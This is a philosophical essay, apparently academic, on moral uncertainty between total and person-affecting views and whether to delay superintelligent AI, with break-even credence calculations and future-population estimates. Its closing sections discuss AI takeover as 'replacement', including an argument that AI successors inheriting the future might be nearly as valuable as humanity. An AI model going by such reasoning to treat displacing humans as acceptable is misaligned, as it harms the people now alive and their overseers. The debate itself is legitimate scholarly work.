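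In their example, 10 billion people are alive with a well-being of 1, $10^{17}$ people with a well-being of 2 will follow if humanity survives, and the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent. Without a background population, an official who holds the average view should give up 2 percent of present well-being to cut that risk by about one percentage point. If the average also includes $10^{13}$ past mammals with a well-being of zero, the same sacrifice is worth making for a cut of one in 200,000. That number of mammals is cautious, because it scales each animal down for its short life and small brain. With $10^{20}$ past vertebrates, the required cut falls to one in a billion, almost exactly what the critical-level view implies.

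For any given background population, the stakes on the average view still level off as the future grows, which is consistent with the theorem. But they can become enormous before leveling off, and they favor survival whenever future people would be better off than the background average. Average well-being among all past animals is extremely hard to estimate. Tarsney and Thomas find it plausible that the average is slightly below zero if the background consists mostly of small wild animals.

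### From the limit to an actual future

A theorem about what happens as a population grows forever does not establish that any real population is large enough. Even the settled supercluster in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* has a finite population, and in a finite future the exchange rate matters a great deal. In the running case, suppose the official gives a life-year for an existing person the same value on both views. With 10 percent credence in the total view, she should delay if the future would contain more than about $4.2 \times 10^{13}$ life-years, and it would contain $7 \times 10^{15}$. If she makes each life-year count a thousand times as much on the person-affecting view, the threshold rises to about $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ and she should launch now. The theorem is true under both exchange rates, so she can't use it to choose between them. Using a common unit and assuming a fairly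 modest future, Greaves and Ord estimate that about 1 percent credence in the total view is enough for that view to decide the extinction scenario.

The theorem also applies only to views that assign comparable numbers to all outcomes. It excludes views that merely rank outcomes, views on which some outcomes can't be ranked or the ranking runs in a circle, and actualist views, on which an outcome's value depends on which outcome actually occurs. Greaves and Ord expect that including actualist views would not change the overall result. They consider excluding incomplete and cyclic rankings a more serious restriction, because it leaves out the approaches of philosophers such as Ralf Bader, David Heyd and Larry Temkin.

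## Comparing the two views through what they agree on

Bostrom planned to analyze the timing of superintelligence from an impersonal perspective too, but he left that for future work, so he didn't need to put the two views on one scale in his 2026 paper. An official who maximizes expected choiceworthiness needs such a scale, but the numbers that represent moral views have no unit.

Those numbers represent how someone who holds the view would rank gambles. Suppose a presentist thinks A is better than B and B is better than C. If she also thinks that B for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between A and C, then the gap in value between A and B equals the gap between B and C. Judgments of this kind determine only the ratios between gaps, which is why multiplying the person-affecting column by 50 in the first example left the view itself unchanged. MacAskill and colleagues set out the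 skeptical conclusion, which they call the arbitrary unit argument: if a moral view is nothing more than such a ranking, it is meaningless to say that a unit on one view is larger than, smaller than or equal to a unit on another.

In the running case, a year's delay costs existing people about 21 billion life-years and gains about 35 trillion on the total view. Let $k$ again be the number of total-view units that one presentist unit is worth. With 0.1 credence in the total view, delay leads by

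$$0.1 \times 3.5 \times 10^{13} - 0.9 \times k \times 2.1 \times 10^{10}$$

Delay is ahead by about 3.5 trillion when $k$ is 1, but launching now is ahead by about 0.3 trillion when $k$ is 200. The two options are equal when $k$ is roughly 185.

### A life-year as the common unit

Common-ground scaling gives two views the same unit on matters they agree about. The first step is to find a set of options for which both views agree on the ratios between all the differences in value. One of those differences is then set to the same size on both views, and each view's own ratios determine the rest. Greaves and Ord credit the approach to the philosophers Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli.

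Totalists and presentists agree about choices that affect only people already alive. If a hospital can give one patient 20 more years or another patient 10, and nobody else's life depends on the choice, both value the 20 years twice as much. So the official can count one life-year of an existing person as 1 on both views, which makes $k$ equal to 1. The two views then differ only about who else counts.

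Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, defends this kind of scaling with an imaginary consequentialist called Clara. She is certain that pleasure is valuable in itself and unsure whether beauty is too. Tarsney argues that she can simply count pleasure in full and beauty in proportion to her credence that it matters. The official can do the same with existing and future people:

$$-2.1 \times 10^{10} + 0.1 \times 3.5 \times 10^{13} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{12}$$

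She has no doubt that existing people count, so her credence multiplies only the second term. In this decision she behaves exactly like someone who is sure that a future life-year is worth a tenth of a present one. Seen this way, choosing delay hardly looks fanatical, because a tenth of 35 trillion life-years is 3.5 trillion, which is still far more than 21 billion.

The scaling seems natural here because it adds no weighting of its own. This also means that nothing offsets the number of future people, so the total view's stakes remain enormous. MacAskill and colleagues put the expected number of future people at tens of trillions or more, and they accept that the total view will then determine almost any choice that affects humanity's long-term future.

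They deny that this counts against the scaling. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists did the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. It would have been absurd to respond by deciding that the planet's destruction must be less bad if Teller was right. If the official dislikes letting a remote possibility decide, she is objecting to maximizing expected value, and her objection applies to uncertainty about bombs as well as uncertainty about ethics.

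### When agreement about ratios is not enough

Sepielli's early version of the method treated agreement about ratios as enough to compare two views, and MacAskill and colleagues show that this can produce contradictions. They compare utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. In their example, the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and both views imply that saving both is twice as good as saving one.

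If the women are 16, saving one is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If they are 64, saving one is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so by the same rule one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones. Sepielli later gave up the proposal.

The running case avoids the contradiction because both of its views simply add up life-years. The contradiction would return if the official's person-affecting view discounted later years at 3 percent, as some of Bostrom's models do, and her total view did not. She could then equate the two views on the value of one year of life now, or on the value of a 1,400-year life, which is worth about 33 years on the person-affecting view and 1,400 on the total view. The second choice makes each unit on the person-affecting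 view about 42 times larger than the first does. Delay is still the better option either way, but the official can no longer claim that agreement between the views settles the scale.

Besides matching ratios, Tarsney requires that the grounds for valuing what the two views share be the same on both. Suppose Clara believes that if pleasure is the only good, its goodness is an objective fact about the universe, but that if beauty is also good, morality is only the pursuit of whatever people happen to care about. Pleasure is good on both views, but Tarsney sees no obvious reason to think it has the same degree of value on both.

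The official could be in this position. Greaves and Ord say that totalists and presentists seem to agree about the nature of value and to disagree only about who bears it. That fits an official who thinks well-being makes the world better and is unsure whose well-being counts, but not one who is drawn to the person-affecting view because she thinks morality consists of what people owe to particular individuals, who could complain if she failed them. For her, a life-year matters on the person-affecting view because somebody has a claim to it, and on the total view because it adds to the sum of good. She can still treat a life-year as equally valuable on both views, but the views themselves don't give her a reason to.

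MacAskill and colleagues think even Tarsney's version assumes too much. Tarsney holds that a good has the same value on different views unless the person has some belief that explains a difference. A skeptic about comparisons between views denies that anyone needs to accept this, and MacAskill and colleagues conclude that Tarsney has not explained what makes such comparisons true.

### Anchors that reverse the verdict

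A comparison of the total and average views can depend heavily on which case is used to put them on a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues consider using a world with only one person, where the total and the average are the same number. On that scale, giving one person in a world of 10 billion an extra unit of well-being adds 1 on the total view and one ten-billionth on the average view, so the total view determines nearly every choice. They quote Brian Hedden's example of a policy that raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness. On the same scale, the policy is worthwhile unless credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion.

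One could instead scale the views so that they give the same value to one person's gain in a world of $10^{100}$ people. This multiplies the average view's numbers by $10^{100}$. In the world of 10 billion, one person's extra unit is then worth $10^{90}$ on the average view and still 1 on the total view, so the total view has almost no influence. The two views do agree about such gains at both population sizes, and no size stands out as the right one for setting the scale. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, cites John Broome for the point that equating one unit of average well-being with one unit of total well-being is implausible, and adds that any other rate seems arbitrary and even more implausible.

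Presentism doesn't have this particular problem. A presentist gives an extra year of an existing person's life the same value whether that person has one contemporary or 10 billion, so the official gets the same unit from any choice that affects only existing people. She could still look at choices that affect people who don't exist yet, though.

The official could instead anchor the comparison on the worst outcome, counting immediate extinction equally on both views because it seems the ultimate catastrophe on either. Compared with a successful launch, existing people would lose about $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ life-years through extinction, and the loss on the total view would be about $7 \times 10^{15}$, so each life-year has to count roughly 620 times as much on the person-affecting view as on the total view. Delay loses existing people about 0.19 percent of what they would lose through extinction,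 while on the total view it gains about 0.5 percent of what would be lost through extinction. Weighted by the official's credence in each view, the loss is 0.17 percent and the gain is 0.05 percent, so the official should launch now.

This anchor is related to the range and variance rules, which aim to give each view equal influence, and it has an awkward implication for people who change their minds. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian who counts only humans with one who counts all sentient creatures, in a world of 100 humans and 800 animals whose lives are half as valuable as human ones. On the natural scale, where each human life is worth 1 on both views, the world is worth 100 on the first view and 500 on the second. A rule that makes the two totals equal cuts the value of the 100 humans on the second view to a fifth of their value on the first, so someone who came to believe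 that animals matter would have to value humans less.

Similarly, an official who anchored on extinction and then became convinced of the total view would have to conclude that a year of her neighbor's life matters about 620 times less than she had thought. But the arguments that convinced her were all about people who don't exist yet. This seems to me a strong reason to prefer the life-year as the anchor, at least for someone whose only doubt is about who counts.

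### Two units, two answers

A person-affecting view can give future people some weight. Suppose the official has 0.9 credence in a softer view, on which a future person's life-year is worth one ten-thousandth of an existing person's, and 0.1 in the total view, on which the two are worth the same. She could then use either kind of life-year as the unit for comparing the views, because both have value on each view.

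| Life-year worth 1 on both views | Expected worth of an existing life-year | Expected worth of a future life-year | Delay's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing person's | 1 | 0.1001 | $+3.5 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Future person's | 9,000 | 1 | $-1.5 \times 10^{14}$ |

Both rows use the same credences and facts. If the unit is an existing life-year, the total view makes future people enormously important. If the unit is a future life-year, the softer view makes existing people enormously important instead, and she should launch.

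The reversal resembles the two-envelopes problem. You hold one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half as much as yours or twice as much, an average of 1.25 times your amount, so apparently you should switch. But after switching, the same argument would favor switching back. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* attributes the mistake to using the amount in your envelope as the unit, since that amount differs between the two cases. If the envelopes hold \$10 and \$20, yours holds \$20 in the case where switching loses and \$10 in the case where it gains. You are equally likely to lose or gain \$10, so there is no reason to switch.

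Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* applies the puzzle to ethics. In its example, you can spare either one human or two elephants some pain. You are evenly split between counting every animal equally and counting by number of neurons, which would make an elephant worth a quarter of a human. If the human counts as 1, the two elephants together are worth either 2 or 0.5, for an average of 1.25. If the pair of elephants counts as 1, the human is worth either 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25.

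The puzzle has a solution when the doubt is purely factual. Suppose you have chosen a measure of pleasure and already measured it in the human, but don't yet know how the elephants will score. Then the calculation that holds the human's score fixed is correct. Reducing Suffering argues that no such solution exists when the doubt is moral, because the two ways of weighing brains are separate value functions, and either can be multiplied by 1,000 without changing how it ranks the options. The essay recommends letting moral views bargain as factions in a moral parliament instead of taking expected values across them.

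The official can answer that her case is closer to that of the measured human. She is sure why a year of life is good for someone alive today, and is unsure only whether the same goodness extends to people not yet born. This supports the table's first row, but only for an official who became uncertain in this way.

MacAskill and colleagues use animals to illustrate the alternative. In their simplified picture of ordinary morality, human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as animal welfare. Someone who comes to believe that the two count equally may have decided either that animals matter 10,000 times more than she thought or that humans matter 10,000 times less. MacAskill and colleagues think both views are legitimate and that a person can have some credence in each. Eating chicken carries a grave moral risk if animals matter more than she thought, but only a small one if humans matter less.

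Which one she should favor depends on what changed her mind. In another of their examples, Sophie gives her family and friends extra weight and then comes to believe that everyone counts equally. If she changed her mind because her ethics would be simpler without special relationships, her family should matter less to her than before. If she changed it because it seemed arbitrary which people she is close to, strangers should matter more.

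By the same reasoning, an official who thinks people's date of birth is an arbitrary reason to neglect them should raise future people to the level of existing ones, which leads to delay. If she instead thinks her contemporaries never had a special claim, she should lower existing people to the level of future ones. Then, even if she thinks an early launch is probably a mistake on the total view, the loss is small compared with what is at stake on her person-affecting view.

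Strict presentists can't take the second route, because a future life-year is worth nothing on their view and so can't serve as a unit. Oddly, a view that gives future people a ten-thousandth of the weight it gives existing people can be compared with the total view on a scale where existing people's interests determine the decision. If it gives future people no weight at all, the only scale left is the one where the total view determines the decision.

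### Where a scale might come from

MacAskill and colleagues think a moral view contains more than a ranking of options. They compare choiceworthiness with mass. It makes sense to ask whether an object has more mass according to one physical theory than according to another. On a realist account of quantities, which they take from the philosopher Brent Mundy, amounts of mass exist independently of the objects that have them. If amounts of choiceworthiness exist in the same way, they form a universal scale on which every view already has a place. Two views could then agree about every ratio between these amounts and still differ, because everything matters twice as much on the first view as on the second. They call the first an amplified version of the second.

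On this account, presentism is a family of views, and the official has to divide her 0.9 credence among them. Most of it presumably belongs to the version that values an existing life-year as much as totalists do. But if she gives as little as one part in 6,000 of her total credence to a version that values it a million times more, that version outweighs everything else in the running case and she should launch. The total view has amplified versions too, and if she divides her credence in it in the same proportions, both sides grow by the same factor and delay is again the better choice.

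Greaves and Ord call a view that multiplies everything by a million "hysterical" and think very low credence in it is reasonable. A universal scale therefore makes the comparison meaningful but doesn't determine how the views compare. MacAskill and colleagues recommend choosing among the versions by the ordinary methods of ethics, such as judging cases and preferring to change one's beliefs as little as possible. They also admit that their account assumes a particular kind of moral realism, so an official who doubts that amounts of choiceworthiness exist independently of anyone's ranking can't rely on it.

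In Stefan Riedener's constructivism, an approach MacAskill and colleagues also find in Ross, comparisons between views follow from what it is reasonable to do when one is unsure between them. If the official judges launching now reasonable given her credences, it follows that an existing life-year counts at least 185 times as much on presentism as on the total view. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation. Someone who thinks Peter Singer may be right about duties to the poor, for example, concludes that she should donate because she already sees how much would be at stake if he were right.

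Constructivism can still constrain the official's choice, because she has to use the same scale for her other decisions. Launching in the running case gives up more than 1,600 expected future life-years for each existing life-year it protects. The official can ask whether she would accept that rate in a choice about storing nuclear waste, where her intuitions may be steadier. If she wouldn't, she has to revise one of the two judgments.

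Subjectivists hold that rationality requires a person to settle on some scale but leaves her wide freedom in choosing it, much as subjective Bayesians think about credences. Two officials with the same credences and forecasts could then choose differently about AI without either making a mistake. An adviser could describe the consequences of each scale but could not tell an official that the one she chose was wrong.

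Makins traces both the comparison problem and swamping to asking how much value a theory assigns to an option. He also looks to the decision-maker, and proposes asking instead how much she desires the option, supposing the theory is true. The official's desires could then supply the common scale. Whether delay still wins depends on how much more she would want it, supposing totalism were true, as the number of future people grew from billions to trillions.

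### If there is no common scale

Hudson and Gracely deny that comparisons between moral views exist, and Broome thinks they are almost always impossible. If they are right about presentism and totalism, the official can't say that more is at stake on the total view, so she doesn't need to worry about swamping. She also can't maximize expected choiceworthiness. If she falls back on My Favorite Theory, she launches, because she has 0.9 credence in the person-affecting view.

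Skeptics' strongest cases involve views that share very little. Tarsney imagines someone split evenly between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent, who must decide whether to kill one person to save several. It is hard to see why killing should become reasonable once it saves seven people rather than six or twelve. But Tarsney argues that such failures are no reason to refuse to compare views that have enough in common to support a comparison.

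Everyday moral talk seems to include such comparisons. MacAskill and colleagues mention Laura, who used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. A skeptic can reply that stealing has only moved down Laura's ranking of possible acts, and that a ranking requires no common unit. MacAskill and colleagues answer that people also weigh moral risks in proportion to how serious they would be, and ranks alone can't explain why that seems reasonable.

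Gustafsson shows that doing without comparisons between the views has its own problem, although he had earlier defended My Favorite Theory and still finds exchange rates between views arbitrary. Suppose the official is evenly split between the two views and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but doesn't know which. She will then choose between a one-sided policy, worth 5 on the view she then favors and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on each. If she follows My Favorite Theory, she will always choose the one-sided policy.

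By her current estimate, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favoring the total view if that view is correct. Her plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on the total view and, by the same reasoning, 3.4 on the person-affecting view. Always compromising would have been worth 4 on both. She can work this out in advance without comparing the two views. Gustafsson finds the same defect in other rules that avoid such comparisons, including variance normalization.

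## How little credence in the total view is enough to decide

An official who takes an existing person's life-year as the common unit can work out how much credence in the total view it takes to make delay the better choice. Let $C$ be the life-years that existing people lose on balance from the delay, and let $F$ be the expected life-years it adds for future people. On the total view delay is better by $F - C$, and on the person-affecting view it is worse by $C$. If her credence in the total view is $q$, delay's lead in expected choiceworthiness is

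$$q\,(F - C) - (1 - q)\,C = qF - C$$

The two options tie at the break-even credence:

$$q^* = \frac{C}{F}$$

If $C$ is negative, existing people gain from the delay, so both views favor it and there is no threshold. If $C$ is larger than $F$, delay is a mistake on both views, and the formula gives a threshold above 1, which no credence can reach.

### Two cases from Greaves and Ord

Greaves and Ord get their figure of about 1 percent from an example with round numbers. In it, humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people per century who each live for 100 years. The present generation can give up 0.1 percent of its lifetime well-being to reduce the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. This sacrifice is equivalent to 7 billion × 0.001, or 7 million whole lives. Over the next 10,000 centuries there would be 10,000 × 7 billion, or 70 trillion lives,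 so the lower risk saves 700 million lives in expectation. $C/F$ is therefore 7 million over 700 million, or 1 percent. They express the result as a ratio of 99 because they compare the total view's net gain of 693 million lives with the person-affecting view's loss of 7 million. Odds of 1 to 99 correspond to a credence of 1 percent.

Their space settlement example gives a far lower threshold. People on Earth accept a 10 percent lower quality of life for a century, and in return humanity settles 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Each planet has a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. If $P$ people live on Earth, the loss is $10P$ years of life at Earth's quality and the gain is $10^9P$, so a credence of one in 100 million in the total view is enough. This assumes the settlement is certain to succeed. With a 1 percent chance of success, the threshold would be one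 in a million.

Greaves and Ord add that the total view would still prevail, on any remotely reasonable credences, with only ten colonies lasting 1,000 years. That is slightly too strong. The gain in that version is $500P$, which puts the threshold at 2 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that an honest inquirer's credence in total and critical-level views should probably be at least 1 percent, and someone with a credence of just 1 percent would stay on Earth.

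### The threshold in the running case

Because a delay in AI also saves some existing people, a larger cut in the risk shrinks $C$ as well as raising $F$. Writing both out gives

$$q^* = \frac{Y}{V}\left(\frac{0.9\,D}{\delta} - P\right)$$

where $Y$ is the number of years that success gives each existing person, $V$ is the number of life-years in the future, $D$ is the number of deaths during the delay, $P$ is now the number of people alive, and $\delta$ is the cut in extinction risk. The table changes only $\delta$ and keeps the running case's other inputs.

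| Cut in extinction risk | Existing people's net loss, $C$ (life-years) | Future people's gain, $F$ (life-years) | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | −13 billion (a gain) | 56 trillion | none, both views favor delay |
| 0.5 points | 21 billion | 35 trillion | 0.06% |
| 0.1 points | 67 billion | 7 trillion | 0.95% |
| 0.01 points | 77 billion | 700 billion | 11% |
| 0.001 points | 78 billion | 70 billion | none, both views oppose delay |

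For a cut just below 0.7 points, the gains and losses of existing people nearly cancel, so the threshold is close to zero. An official then needs very little credence in the total view to follow it, and existing people lose very little on balance if she does. For small cuts, $C$ stays near 78 billion life-years, so making the cut ten times smaller raises the threshold roughly tenfold.

If the official has 10 percent credence in the total view, delay is better when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.011 percentage points, for instance from 10 percent to 9.989 percent. For reductions between 0.011 and 0.69 points, the total view makes delay the better choice even though the view she mostly believes opposes it. If her credence in the total view were only 1 percent, that range would start at about 0.1 points. It would still include the running case, but a year of safety work would have to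 reduce the risk by nearly ten times as much to justify the delay.

The 0.001 points of extinction risk in the bottom row can still matter to a totalist. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending on AI safety would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by at least that much. They assume that there is a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that the money would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates.

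Suppose the money would otherwise go to bed nets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 250,000 lives in all. If the catastrophe would be extinction, the safety work saves about 81,000 existing people in expectation, and adds a billion future lives if the future is the size assumed in the running case. Choosing the safety work therefore saves 169,000 fewer existing people, and the break-even credence in the total view is about 0.02 percent. A year's delay that achieved the same cut in risk would deprive existing people of the equivalent of nearly 56 million lifetimes, and even a totalist should reject it if the future is confined to Earth.

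### How many people the future might hold

The running case assumes $10^{14}$ future lives of 70 years each. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates the same number if humanity never leaves Earth. He multiplies a lifespan of a million years, in line with other mammal species, by 11 billion lives a century, the population the United Nations projects for 2100. The age of our own species instead suggests that natural causes will not drive it extinct for at least another 87,000 years, which gives about $10^{13}$ lives. If humanity lasts about as long as the typical gap between mass extinctions, the total is $10^{16}$.

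Space settlement raises the estimates much further. The Sun emits about two billion times the power that reaches Earth, and Newberry scales the population up in proportion, to around 20 quintillion lives a century. Over 2.5 billion years, that comes to about $10^{27}$ lives in the Solar System alone. If people can also exist as software, he estimates $10^{18}$ lives for Earth and $10^{30}$ for the Solar System.

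Greaves and MacAskill use his scenarios to make three estimates of the expected number of future beings. Their main estimate is $10^{24}$, which they think any reasonable calculation would exceed. They are sympathetic to the worry that this figure depends on speculative scenarios, so they also use a low estimate of $10^{18}$ and a restricted estimate of $10^{14}$, calculated with no credence in space settlement or digital minds.

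The next table gives the break-even credence for each size of future, with 70 years per life throughout.

| Future | Lives | Threshold, 0.5-point cut | Threshold, 0.01-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, judging by our species' age | $10^{13}$ | 1 in 160 | none, both views oppose delay |
| Earth, judging by other mammals | $10^{14}$ | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 9 |
| Earth, judging by mass extinctions | $10^{16}$ | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 900 |
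| Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate | $10^{18}$ | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 91,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | $10^{24}$ | 1 in 16 trillion | 1 in 91 billion |
| Solar System | $10^{27}$ | 1 in 16 quadrillion | 1 in 91 trillion |

If humanity stays on Earth, the official's credence in the total view can change the answer. For example, if humanity lasts as long as other mammals, someone with 5 percent credence and someone with 20 percent would disagree about a delay that cuts the risk by 0.01 points. In the bottom rows, no realistic difference in credence changes the answer. People can't tell whether their credence in a moral view is one in a billion or one in a trillion, and an official with any appreciable doubt about the person-affecting view has a credence in the total view far above both.

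Newberry warns that his report is a working draft that likely contains errors, and some of the figures don't follow from his inputs. He says he multiplies the Solar System's population by the number of stars to get the population of a settled Milky Way. With 100 billion stars, this gives about $10^{30}$ lives a century, but he prints $10^{25}$. He also describes a very skeptical reader who gives settlement of the Solar System one chance in 10,000, rules out anything larger, and expects almost no resources to go to digital people. He calculates an expected future of $10^{28}$ lives for that reader, but the inputs multiply to about $10^{23}$. Even with $10^{23}$ lives, the threshold for a 0.5-point cut is around one in 1.6 trillion.

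### Whether the large future is attainable

Humanity might survive the arrival of AI and still never have a large future. To allow for this, the official multiplies $F$ by the chance that such a future is attainable. If the future in the running case has a one in ten chance of being attainable, and there would otherwise be no future people, the threshold rises from 0.06 percent to 0.6 percent. If the chance is one in a thousand, the threshold rises to 61 percent.

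These adjustments have much less effect if the official allows for futures far larger than the one she started with. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50 percent chance of no future beings only halves the expected number. But a 1 percent chance of a trillion beings a century for 100 million years raises the expected number to about a hundred times the total from 10 billion a century for a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches $10^{14}$ lives from a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts a billion years on Earth. An official could therefore think the running case's future is much too large to be likely and still accept its size as the expected number.

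Keeping the average near $10^{14}$ requires extreme confidence that nothing much bigger will happen. A one-in-ten-trillion chance of the settled Solar System scenario adds as many expected lives as the Earth-bound scenario. A one-in-a-million chance raises the expected future to $10^{21}$ lives and lowers the threshold for a 0.5-point cut to about one in 16 billion. Greaves and MacAskill argue that near-certainty against space settlement would be overconfident, because there is no known scientific obstacle to it. That seems right for settlement itself, but the scenario in the table also assumes a population that uses the Sun's whole output for billions of years. There is no track record from which to judge whether the probability of that scenario is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, so the threshold is just as uncertain.

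An official who relies on a remote chance of settlement is also multiplying two small probabilities. If she has 1 percent credence in the total view and sees one chance in a billion of filling the Solar System, she would delay for a possibility whose joint probability, before counting the effect of the delay, is one in 100 billion. The formula gives the same result for 1 percent credence in the total view and a guaranteed future of $10^{18}$ lives. She may well regard the two cases differently, because in the second she is uncertain only about ethics.

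### Longer lives and continuing risk

The remaining inputs matter less within their usual ranges, but extreme values of some can make the threshold much higher. Each row below changes one input in the running case and keeps the 0.5-point cut in risk.

| Change to the running case | Break-even credence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| Success gives existing people 60 more years each | 0.003% |
| Success gives them 14,000 years | 0.6% |
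| Success gives them 700,000 years | 31% |
| An existing person's life-year counts 1,000 times as much on the person-affecting view | 38% |
| Extinction risk after launch stays at 0.001% a year | 0.4% |
| It stays at 0.01% a year | 4% |
| It stays at 0.1% a year | 18% |

In Bostrom's 60-year case, the underlying processes of aging may remain unsolved. The true threshold would then probably be even lower, or there would be no threshold, because most people who die during a year's delay are old, and an early launch would do little for them without a treatment for aging.

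At the other extreme, he mentions uploaded minds with backup copies, which could live vastly longer than 1,400 years. In the 700,000-year row, existing people live as long as humanity does in the running case. The stakes on the person-affecting view are then astronomical too, so a low credence in the total view is no longer enough for it to prevail. A low credence would be enough again if the population also spread through space, because that would add future people without increasing the number of existing people.

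The row with the multiplier of 1,000 does not use the common unit. If a life-year counts $k$ times as much on the person-affecting view as on the total view, the threshold becomes $kC/(F + (k-1)C)$, which equals $C/F$ when $k$ is 1.

The last three rows concern what happens after a successful launch. A constant extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year leaves humanity 1,000 years on average, so 10 billion people at a time would live about 10 trillion life-years instead of 7,000 trillion. The risk also cuts existing people's life expectancy from 1,400 years to about 580. Because $F$ shrinks 700-fold and $C$ only 2.4-fold, the threshold rises from 0.06 to 18 percent. These thresholds are slightly too low because they count 10 billion future people from the first year after launch.

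Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that surviving to some date is worth as much as we can expect from the time after it, which depends on how likely humanity is to keep surviving. He notes that when Toby Ord writes about an extraordinarily vast and valuable future, Ord is describing humanity's potential, not making a forecast. A pessimist could agree about the potential and still expect humanity to lose it.

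Ord thinks that the present level of risk is unsustainable and probably won't last more than a few centuries. According to Newberry, he puts the total risk of existential catastrophe at about 17 percent over the next century. If extinction risk stayed at that level for three centuries after the launch and then vanished, humanity would have a 57 percent chance of surviving. The threshold would rise only from 0.061 to 0.065 percent, because the risk also removes much of what existing people stand to gain. If the risk stayed at 17 percent a century forever, humanity could expect only about 540 more years, and the threshold would be 22 percent. An official with 10 percent credence in the total view would therefore delay if the risk ended after three centuries and launch if it never ended.

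The official is unlikely to be certain which case she is in. Newberry argues that the possibility of lasting safety affects the average far more than the possibility of high risk, because high risk can only reduce humanity's expected lifespan toward zero, while lasting safety could extend it by hundreds of millions of years. Suppose she is 99 percent sure that the 17 percent risk is permanent and sees a 1 percent chance of the running case's future, which has no such risk. Her threshold then falls from 22 percent to about 1.6 percent, so she delays after all.

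## When the total view is itself unsure whether delay helps

The break-even credences show when the total view determines the decision, but not which option it favors. In the running case, it favors delay because of two assumptions: an extra year of safety work makes a catastrophe less likely, and a catastrophe leaves nothing of value behind. If either assumption is false, the same enormous stakes can favor launching now.

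Let $V$ again be the number of life-years in a future that humans run, and $\delta$ the amount by which delay cuts the risk of catastrophe. Let $a$ be the worth of whatever follows a catastrophe, as a fraction of the worth of the human-run future, and let $h$ be the probability that averting the catastrophe makes a lasting difference. The expected gain for future people is then

$$F = \delta\,h\,(1-a)\,V$$

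In the running case, $a$ is 0 and $h$ is 1. The gain from delay becomes a loss if delay raises the risk, making $\delta$ negative, or if the world after a catastrophe would be better than the human-run one, making $a$ greater than 1.

Delay might well raise the risk, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers, as Bostrom warns. Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that a pause also interrupts the process by which technologies become safe. Planes, elevators and anesthesia improved because widespread use exposed problems, which engineers fixed in the next version. Barnett, who started the AI company Mechanize, thinks AI is following the same pattern and that delay would hardly reduce a risk he already considers very low. A commenter replied that people adapt less easily when a technology changes very fast, so the pattern is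 a poor argument for acceleration. The pattern also requires that people survive the failures and can fix what caused them.

The total view could value speed for its own sake. In an online discussion, *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, one participant noted that if the value of the world doubled every year forever, starting a year earlier would double the value of the whole future. Another replied that about 300 doublings would use up the atoms in the universe. Once growth stops, an earlier start adds roughly one more year at the final level, which is small compared with a future of millions of years.

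### A catastrophe that leaves successors

Barnett's main objection concerns $a$. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone might also end any chance of complex life spreading from Earth, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build a civilization of their own and perhaps settle other stars. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the 8 billion people now alive, but the astronomical future would still happen, with AIs living in it instead of humans.

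Barnett had made the same point in February 2025, in *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*. Utilitarians are supposed to count well-being equally wherever it occurs, so to argue for delay they need evidence that an AI civilization would contain less of it. Barnett grants that such a case is possible but says people rarely make it. He suspects that most of them just want the human species to continue, and he asks why replacement by AI is so much worse than replacement by the next human generation, since everyone now alive dies in both cases.

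Setting $a$ near zero is more common. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a prevailing approach that treats misaligned AI takeover, like extinction, as a future of roughly no value. The table shows how the running case changes as $a$ rises, if the official has 10 percent credence in the total view and counts an existing person's life-year equally on both views.

| Worth of what follows a catastrophe ($a$) | Equivalent change in the chance of a good future | Gain for future people (life-years) | Delay's lead |
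|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 points | +35 trillion | +3.5 trillion |
| 0.9 | +0.05 points | +3.5 trillion | +330 billion |
| 0.99 | +0.005 points | +350 billion | +14 billion |
| 0.994 | +0.003 points | +210 billion | about 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −21 billion |
| 1.1 | −0.05 points | −3.5 trillion | −370 billion |

For a convinced totalist, a net change of 0.0003 percentage points in the chance of a good future matters as much as the 21 billion life-years that existing people lose. At 10 percent credence in the total view, the change must be ten times larger, but 0.003 points is still far less than the half point by which delay cuts the risk. The official should therefore launch only if the AI-run future would be worth at least 99.4 percent as much as the human-run one.

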